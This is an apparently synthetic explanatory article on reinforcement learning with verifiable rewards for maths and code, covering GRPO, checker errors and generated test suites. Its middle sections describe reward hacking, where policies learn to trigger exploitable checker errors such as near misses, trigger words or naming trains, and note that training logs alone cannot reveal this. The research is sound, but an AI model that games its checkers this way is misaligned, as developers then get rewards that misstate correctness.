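# Verifiable rewards for reinforcement learning on code and reasoning without ground truth

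## What a verifiable reward is and which parts of it can be missing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks every attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts with high marks become more probable. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where an attempt ends in something definite, such as a number or a program that runs. The method does not require worked solutions for the model to imitate, but somebody usually has to supply the marking program with a correct answer or a set of tests for every problem.

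Models were trained with verifiable rewards before the term existed. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier systems, including CodeRL (2022) and RLEF (2024), that rewarded a model when its programs passed unit tests, which are short checks that run a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, applied the same principle to mathematics and instruction following and introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The method became famous with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and a prescribed format. Its accuracy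 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete response it produces is called a rollout. In each training step, the policy produces a group of rollouts for each problem, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. A checker, which is any automatic procedure for scoring responses, gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 or 0. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average and changes the policy's parameters to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem.

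A rollout's standing against its group is its advantage. The usual formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The average is 0.25 and σ is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Software that divides the sum of squared differences from the average by 7 instead of 8 gets +1.62 and −0.54. Every word of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a correct answer reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any bad steps.

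If all 8 rollouts score alike, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones, and σ sets its strength. That strength peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly, falls to 0.33 when one rollout in eight is correct, and is zero when the group is unanimous. But the advantage of each correct rollout grows as correct rollouts become rarer. A lone correct rollout among eight gets +2.65, more than either of the two in the example above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases because it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never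 solves.

How often a group of rollouts gives no signal depends on the problem's difficulty. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme case, a small model that at first solved only 0.08% of a set of grade-school word problems. At that rate, a group of 8 was all wrong with probability 0.994, and a run of 200 steps would have produced only about 40 informative groups out of 6,400. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups were then informative.

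GRPO receives a reward of one or zero for each response and makes the responses that scored one more likely, regardless of how the scores were produced, so only the checker can tie the training to correct answers.

### Checker and reference

A checker often compares a response with a trusted reference, which many researchers call the ground truth. The reference can be an answer key, a test suite, a program known to be correct, or a formal statement of what a program must do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, writes the reward as V(x, y, y*), where V is the checker, x the problem, y the response and y* the reference. Either V or y* can be missing while the other is present.

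| | An exact checker exists | No exact checker exists |
|---|---|---|
| **A reference exists** | A sum with an answer key | A science question with a free-form answer |
| **No stored reference exists** | A Countdown arithmetic puzzle | An unsolved problem stated in ordinary prose |

For the sum, the checker pulls the last number out of the response and compares it with the answer key. *Tulu 3* used this procedure on 7,473 grade-school problems.

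A Countdown puzzle gives a few numbers and a target, such as 2, 5 and 10 with the target 40. If a rollout's answer is (10 − 2) × 5, a short program checks that it equals 40 and uses only the permitted numbers. No one has to solve the puzzle beforehand, because the problem states the target. *Tulu 3* also has nearly 15,000 prompts of this sort, each with a constraint on the response, such as a word limit, and a function that tests whether the response meets it.

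The free-form science answer is hard to compare with the key. The key may contain a sentence about why a reaction slows down, and a correct rollout may make the same point in different words. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Another language model can do the comparison, but it makes errors of its own.

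The unsolved problem has neither part, but it lacks a checker only because of how people have stated it. If a mathematician translates a conjecture into the language of Lean, software that checks formal proofs, the conjecture has an exact checker even though nobody has proved it yet, which puts it in the same category as the Countdown puzzle.

Developers often rewrite problems so that an exact checker will work. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, converted the answers to its 17,000 mathematics problems into whole numbers. Where the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* lists 22,000 science questions, all multiple-choice with four to eight options, and explains that DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Multiple choice lets a policy earn reward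 by guessing. With four options, a guessing policy gets 2 of 8 rollouts right on average, and GRPO then gives each correct guess the same advantage, +1.73, as a sound derivation.

### Wrong verdicts

A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. If a sorting program crashes on an empty list but no test includes one, the test suite produces a false positive. If the answer key has 1/2 and a rollout ends in 0.5, a checker that compares the two character by character produces a false negative.

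Both kinds of error occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. The same audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. The reference can also be wrong. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are incorrect, and even a flawless checker would enforce those mistakes. Keeping the reference and the comparison rule distinct is useful in practice because improving the rule does not correct a wrong reference.

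What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not an error if only the answer matters. On hard problems, a single false positive can have a large effect, because if all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets the full +2.65 advantage. The damage over a whole run depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce such errors.

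### When checking is easier than solving

Countdown works without an answer key because a proposed expression can be evaluated instantly, even though finding one takes a search. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases where an answer is easier to check than to find. An antiderivative can be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at sampled points. A mathematician may need years to discover a proof that Lean checks in seconds. Running a program against its tests takes far less effort than writing it.

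Some of these easy checks establish only part of what we need to know. Passing twenty tests shows that a program is right on those twenty inputs, but establishing that it is right on every permitted input can be harder than writing it. Lean checks a proof of the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

For other tasks, checking an answer is only slightly easier than producing one, or no easier. Checking a long proof in ordinary prose means following every step, which takes much of the skill needed to write it. Essays have no agreed checking procedure. A check can also be too slow to use often. Guo and colleagues applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because slow evaluations held up training. When a language model checks answers without a reference, wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch.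 In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a verifier rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones.

### Why labels run short

He et al. give two reasons to expect a shortage of trusted answers. First, people have to produce them, which is expensive at scale. Second, as models reach or pass expert level in a field, fewer people can reliably say what the right answer is.

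As a policy trained with GRPO improves, it begins to answer some problems correctly on every attempt in a group, and those problems drop out of the training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) measured this in a run on competition mathematics with groups of 8. Rewards did not vary in 58.77% of steps overall, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *DAPO* observed the same trend and raised its AIME score from 42 to 50 by discarding unanimous groups and sampling replacements. Filtering saves computation on updates, but it cannot create problems of the right difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the problems a model can still learn from as a band that narrows as the model improves. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems, for which trusted answers are hardest to get.

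### Information from outside the policy

A reward can use no human labels and still draw on information from outside the policy. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, needs no answer key, and its result doesn't depend on how much probability the policy assigns to the code. Suppose seven of eight rollouts call a library function that does not exist, while the eighth avoids it and solves the problem. A reward for agreeing with the majority gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65. A reward for running correctly, which also uses no human labels, reverses both signs.

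He and colleagues divide rewards into intrinsic and external. Intrinsic rewards come from the policy itself, either from its confidence in its own output or from agreement among its rollouts, as in the majority-vote reward. External rewards come from other sources, such as a compiler, a proof checker or existing text. The paper argues that only external rewards can keep training a model beyond what it has already learned. For software, Masud and colleagues similarly separate deterministic tools, which do not depend on any model, from learned evaluators, whose judgements can drift as models change.

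A check can be independent of the policy and still establish too little. An empty program may compile, so a policy rewarded only for compiling could learn to write nothing. A good reward needs a check that is reasonably independent of the policy and establishes enough about the output.

Some rewards are hard to classify as internal or external to the model. He et al. trained two small models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and had each model judge its own solutions. The share of rewards that matched the true ones fell around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. Both models ended well ahead of versions rewarded for confidence. He et al. call this reward external because it exploits the gap in difficulty between checking and solving. That seems generous, since the verdicts came from the policy's own parameters, and the smaller model, before any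 instruction tuning, learned with one wording of the judging prompt and failed with another. A few lines of code that evaluate the expression would not have depended on a prompt's wording.

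## How errors in a reward change what the model learns

A model can still learn well from a checker whose mistakes are random, though more slowly, because correct rollouts still earn more reward than wrong ones on average. But if some feature of a wrong response causes the checker to accept it, the policy can learn to produce that feature, and accuracy can fall while the reward rises.

### How random errors weaken the signal

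Suppose a checker accepts wrong responses at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b. A wrong rollout then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. A checker that never errs has J = 1.

Only this difference affects training, because subtracting the group's average cancels any reward that correct and wrong rollouts share. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J = 0.7, and 2 of a group's 8 rollouts are correct. Correct rollouts receive 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the group's average is 0.275. Correct rollouts are therefore 0.525 above the average and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker, they would be 0.75 above and 0.25 below, so the errors multiply both distances by 0.7.

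At J = 0, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so training no longer favours correct responses on average. When J is below 0, wrong responses get more reward on average than correct ones, so training makes wrong responses more common.

This result rests on two assumptions. First, the advantages are mean-centred, with the group's average reward subtracted and no other adjustment made. Second, the errors depend only on correctness, so every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted, regardless of its form or the problem it answers.

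GRPO departs from the first assumption because it also divides by σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between a correct and a wrong rollout then becomes J/σ, and errors change σ as well. Random errors do the most harm on the hardest problems, where few rollouts are correct. In a very large group with a quarter of the rollouts correct, the error rates above shrink the gap to 68% of its value without errors, close to the 70% that J alone gives. If only 1% of the rollouts are correct, the same error rates shrink it to 23%, because accepted wrong rollouts outnumber accepted correct ones by about twelve to one.

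Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is above 0, errors change how fast the model learns but not the final result. At J = 0.5, for example, training should need roughly twice as many steps. In their analysis, errors do affect the final result when developers add a KL penalty, a common term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves it less accurate no matter how long it trains.

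### Experiments with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests to get the true verdict on each rollout, then flipped verdicts at chosen rates. They used groups of 8 rollouts, no KL penalty, 1,410 training steps and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

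| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J correctly predicted the direction of learning in every setting. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one, but they were too short to show whether they would have caught up.

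At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives, and the division by σ is one possible reason. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, in groups of 8, the expected gap between a correct and a wrong rollout is about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.60 if they are all false positives. In theory, false negatives do more harm late in training. Once the policy solves nearly every problem, its remaining error after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t² if the checker makes no false negatives, but only 1/t if it makes some. Rad and colleagues' runs were far from that stage.

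Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found what looks like much greater tolerance of reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of the group's average. They reversed every reward for a random 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and its best score was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which gives J = 0.

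A second experiment by Lv and colleagues makes this tolerance less impressive. They rewarded the same model for using stock reasoning phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. It reached 70.21% before its responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore required no information about correctness. Training with correct rewards raised the score by less than six points more, and flipping 40% of those rewards removed about two thirds of that gain.

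The tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning. That seems plausible, since J describes an average over many groups, and a policy that seldom solves a problem contributes few correct rollouts to that average. A developer therefore cannot predict from J alone whether a given model will learn.

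The effect of errors also depends on how they fall within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models on 374 short Python problems and flipped 10% of the test results in several patterns. In one pattern they reversed all the results for a group at once, and in another they reversed the results of individual rollouts. J is 0.8 in both cases. On 90 held-out problems, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with group flips and 0.864 with rollout flips. GLM4 9B's best scores were 0.905, 0.900 and 0.866, respectively.

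Flipping every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, which matches the prediction from J. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts can also create differences within a group where there should be none. If all eight rollouts fail every test, a group flip gives them all the same reward and the advantages stay at zero. With independent 10% flips, 57% of such groups contain at least one false reward, which gives wrong rollouts positive advantages. These false advantages cancel over many groups, but they make each update more erratic.

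Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they assumed that flipping individual outputs would do little harm. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that flipping whole questions (group flips) does less harm than flipping individual outputs (rollout flips). The size of the difference is uncertain because Plesner and colleagues ran the rollout flips only once or twice per model. They repeated the group flips more often, and Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of clean training up to a 20% flip rate, although the 95% interval there extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, conditions under which the theory does not guarantee recovery.

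### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

All these experiments flipped rewards at random, but real checkers usually make systematic errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while the probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property, such as the format of the answer. The checker that rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2 makes a systematic false negative, which a policy can learn to avoid by writing fractions. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

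In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise exact checker. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the exact checker, two small models improved from about 20% correct to about 90% in 500 steps. The researchers then chose triggers, which were features of a response such as its format, its wording or how close its answer was to the correct one. They made the checker give the wrong verdict whenever a trigger appeared.

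Random errors mostly delayed learning, as J predicts, and so did systematic false negatives. Even a checker that at first rejected almost every correct response only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every rollout earned the reward. A group of rollouts that all get the same reward provides no training signal, so accuracy stopped rising. When a word triggered the false positives, final accuracy depended on which word it was. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with one trigger word and 0.6% with another.

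The more harmful word belonged to a style of answering that usually led to wrong results. The models adopted the whole style instead of inserting the word into their normal answers, and they lost the ability to do the sums. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an exact checker. Among common triggers, those with a negative value led to collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau, in which accuracy stops short of what an exact checker achieves. Rare triggers with a positive value could also spread because they accompanied correct reasoning, but rare ones with a negative value mostly died out.

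A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the trained model will be. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because its errors all rewarded guesses that were wrong in the same direction. J also changes during such a run. It can start close to 1 and approach 0 once the policy has learned to trigger the error.

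When an exact checker replaced the faulty one on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required the exact checker on every second step. Even then, most models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Exploitable errors also occur in ordinary deterministic checkers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees several trains, some heading east and some west, and must state a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right direction, so a response could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The researchers trained two identical models in the same way except for the checker. With the original checker, the gap between the reward and the true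 success rate began to grow partway through training. The second checker had a few lines changed so that it renamed the trains before testing the rule, which made a list of names useless, and the gap stayed near zero.

Language models that act as verifiers can be exploited similarly. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, the rewards from a 4-billion-parameter verifier kept rising while the policy's true score fell from 0.704 to 0.652. But not every systematic error is exploitable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), unit tests that accepted some wrong programs did not make those programs more common.

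Wrong reference answers are also systematic errors, because they affect particular problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Earlier research had found a loss of only about 5% from labels that were supposedly all wrong. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm that published a summary of the work, attributes the smaller loss to the many correct answers still among those labels.

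The simple theory also doesn't predict what happened when all labels were wrong. Correct answers then never earned a reward, so J was negative and the policy should have collapsed, but it only lost accuracy. This may be because the reward still favoured finished, readable answers. A wrong label can also leave most rewards correct, since a wrong rollout still earns nothing unless it matches the label. This is why majority voting can work better than its label accuracy suggests.

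### Wrong answers that recur across problems

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more likely on others. The standard picture leaves this out because it treats each problem separately. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the consequences with a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplications. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one.

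In one experiment, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy was 84.0%.

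Suppose the shared wrong answer is 51. Training raises the probability of 51 on all problems when the reward accepts it on one of them, and lowers it when the reward rejects it, because a rejected answer gets a negative advantage. As a rough rule, 51 gains on the correct answer if the fraction of its total probability that falls on problems where it is accepted exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and fade later. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer between problems no longer made a difference.

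The rise to 16.0% is less reliable than the fall to 2.5% because it came largely from one run that ended at 56%, and the median run finished below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as large, all ten runs moved sharply towards the shared error. Two repairs to a checker that remove the same number of errors can lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart. A developer with limited time should first fix the mistakes that the model already makes on many problems. Whether the effect is as strong in large language models remains untested.

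### What a training log can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when a rising reward hides falling accuracy. They assume a fixed checker with no false negatives and treat training as a smooth climb in average reward, an idealisation known as gradient flow. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward has gone up by a fifth, but correct responses have fallen from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, correctness falls whenever

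p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The analysis also shows when q grows. For each of three groups of responses, correct (G), accepted but wrong (H) and rejected (N), let s be the change in the model's parameters that most quickly makes the group more likely. Then q grows if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. It can also be negative, in which case it curbs accepted errors. The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the reward, so an increase in that share can lead to further increases.

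Moya and colleagues prove that a training log alone cannot show whether a checker accepts wrong responses. If the same checker accepts only correct responses in one case and some wrong ones in another, the policy still gets the same rewards and makes the same updates in both, so the logs are identical. A monitor that relies only on the log therefore cannot tell the cases apart, and a correction based on the log alone cannot guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct responses.

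Breaking this deadlock requires information from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues get it by auditing a sample of accepted responses to find out whether they are truly correct. In a language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed the trend. The proof still allows for a person to catch some exploits by reading the rollouts and noticing that they are nonsense, because that person's knowledge of the task is also outside information.

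### When random rewards appear to work

The result that fits the theory worst is that a model can improve when trained with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, rewards unrelated to its answers. J is 0 for such rewards, so under the theory the model should not have improved. But its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

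Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can change each word's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.01 hits the upper limit at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20%, so the upper limit doesn't affect it. Random pushes up and down should cancel, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on rare words, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, and strengthening that tendency could raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study that disputes this account, finding that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gain and that other model families improve too.

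Another explanation is contamination, where the model has seen the test problems before the experiment. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports a test on newly generated calculations that the model could not have memorised. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed at most small, unstable gains with random rewards, and collapsed rapidly with inverted rewards. These results match the predictions for J values of 1, 0 and −1.

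*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the pattern depends on how well a model already handles the type of task, and that contamination alone cannot explain it. A model with strong mathematical skills may need only a little training to use them, whatever the reward. The phrase-reward experiment by Lv and colleagues fits this view, although it too used a Qwen model and MATH-500.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies differ too much in their prompts, models and clipping to show how much each contributes. But none of them implies that random rewards taught the model mathematics. The 21.4-point gain must come from abilities or memories that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, so only 7.7 points of the gain from correct rewards can be attributed to their correctness. The gain from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random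 rewards improved little or got worse.

A new reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points has therefore done no better than random rewards. This is a particular problem for methods without trusted labels, because their rewards may carry little information about correctness, and the benchmark score will not reveal this. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. More convincing evidence would include a comparison with random rewards, a second model family, and test problems written after the model's training data was collected.

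## Using a correct program to judge new programs

For code, a program that already solves the problem can supply the information about correctness that random rewards lack. Programmers have written correct solutions to tens of thousands of contest problems. Each of these reference programs produces the right output for any valid input, so nobody has to write the expected outputs by hand.

A checker built on a reference program generates inputs that the problem permits, runs the reference program on them to get the expected outputs, runs the candidate program on the same inputs, and compares the results. The candidate typically earns 1 if every output matches and every run finishes within the time limit, and 0 otherwise. None of the expected outputs come from the policy being trained.

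### What agreement on a set of inputs shows

A candidate that matches the reference program on n inputs may still differ from it on other permitted inputs, and there are usually far too many to test them all.

Suppose a program must decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A candidate that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2. Twenty random inputs miss that case 82% of the time. A checker could compare the candidate with a correct program on all 100 inputs to determine whether they are equivalent, but it cannot test every possible input when the input is a list of 100,000 numbers.

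Random testing can limit how often a candidate is likely to differ from the reference program. If they differ on a fraction ε of inputs, the candidate passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 passes, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3%. But this holds only for the distribution that produced the inputs, and an input that is rare there may be common in use. It also assumes that the candidate wasn't selected because it passed, whereas reinforcement learning favors programs that pass. When training reuses the same stored inputs, as it often does, a wrong program that passes once will pass whenever the policy writes it again.

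### Generating inputs that catch wrong programs

The value of the reward therefore depends on the choice of inputs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give an example in which random inputs are not enough. The input is a tree, in which every node except the root is connected to one parent node above it by an edge of a given length. The program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A fast program works down from the root and finds each node's distance by adding the length of one edge to its parent's distance. A slow program walks all the way up to the root from each node separately.

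Both programs give the right answer, so only running time can distinguish them. In a tree of 100,000 nodes, each attached to a randomly chosen earlier node, the average node is about 11 edges from the root. The slow program needs around 1.1 million steps and finishes easily. If the tree is a single chain, the average distance is about 50,000 edges and the slow program needs 5 billion steps, too many for a typical contest time limit. A random generator will practically never produce a chain that long, so someone has to write that test deliberately.

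HARDTESTGEN, the system that He and colleagues built, gives this job to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model produces inputs in four ways:

- It writes 10 small inputs directly, imitating the samples in the problem statement.
- It writes a program that returns a random valid input, and the system runs that program 20 times. These inputs can be far larger than anything the model could write out itself.
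- If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", it writes a separate generator for each category instead, and the system runs each one 10 times. Purely random inputs might have the answer "no" almost every time.
- It describes several flawed programs, works out which inputs would make them fail or run too long, and writes a generator for each such case. The system runs each of these 10 times as well.

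The last kind, which He and colleagues call hacking inputs, can catch mistakes that the others miss. In one problem, a program must determine whether repeatedly multiplying n by 2 or 3 can produce m, and in how many steps. GPT-4o's generator for the answer "no" always picks an m that is not a multiple of n. Suppose a candidate program divides m by n and counts the factors of 2 and 3 without checking whether anything is left over. It would report that 1 can become 5 in zero steps, yet it would pass every input from that generator and all 10 that GPT-4o wrote directly. The hacking generator pairs an n of at most 5 with an m above 400 million. These inputs are intended to slow down brute-force searches, but 10 of them almost always expose the missing check too.

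GPT-4o also writes a validator, a function that checks whether an input is within the limits in the problem statement. The system discards inputs that fail this check, because a correct program may crash or print meaningless output on an invalid input and so wrongly lose its reward.

To get the expected outputs, the system runs up to eight human-written reference programs on all the inputs. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the system uses the shared outputs for the tests. Requiring two programs to agree offers some protection against a faulty reference program.

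For most problems, comparing the output text directly is enough, but 25.4% need a special comparison function, which GPT-4o also writes. One problem requires T divided by X, to within 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed the tests in TACO, an older dataset that compares the text exactly. Another problem requires two different numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other. Many pairs are correct, so the comparison function ignores the reference output and checks whether the candidate's pair meets those conditions.

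This arrangement limits the damage that GPT-4o's mistakes can do. A poor generator may let wrong programs through, but every expected output still comes from human-written code. A mistake in a comparison function is more serious because it changes verdicts directly. For about a quarter of the problems, the reward therefore depends partly on how accurately a language model interpreted the task. The system produced tests for 26,600 of the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues tried, at an average cost of $0.23 each. They released the tests as a dataset called HARDTESTS.

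*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar components but has them correct one another. One language-model agent writes a generator with adjustable settings, such as the size and shape of the input, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. A second agent writes a validator that reports which rule an invalid input breaks. The first agent uses these reports to revise its generator until all the inputs pass, whereas HARDTESTGEN discards invalid inputs. The sample inputs in the problem statement test the validator, since a validator that rejects them must be wrong, but they cannot catch one that overlooks a rule. A third agent writes a checker program for each problem so that the tests can accept any correct answer when there are several.

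Wang and colleagues applied their validators to the original CodeContests, a widely used dataset whose creators made most of its tests by altering existing inputs. Only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were valid. On over 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the dataset's tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, partly because some inputs were invalid and partly because it had no checkers for problems with several correct answers. A policy training on those problems would rarely receive a reward, even for correct programs.

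Later systems also test the testing tools. *AutoCode*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), has a language model write three validators and 40 trial inputs, 30 of which are only slightly invalid, and keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. *CodeHacker*, by Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), first attacks the validator and checker to find and repair their weaknesses, then looks for an input that makes a particular wrong program fail. Its agent reads the program, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected bug, and writes a generator for inputs that trigger the bug. An attack counts only if the input is valid, the reference program handles it, and the target program fails. This approach could suit reinforcement learning well, because the wrong programs that are most important to catch are the ones the policy is currently writing.

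### Why tests become less reliable on hard problems

A test suite sorts programs into right and wrong, so we can measure it like any other classifier. Its recall is the share of correct programs that it accepts. Its precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which depends on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with. If that share is π, the recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

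precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, precision is 95%. If only 2% are correct, as on a harder problem, precision is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28%, so nearly three quarters of the rewards go to wrong programs. J is 0.9 in both cases.

He et al. measured this on 1,253 contest problems. For each problem, they had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, write 10 programs. They compared each test suite's verdicts on these programs with those of the official tests or the contest site.

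| Difficulty | TACO precision | TACO recall | HARDTESTS precision | HARDTESTS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
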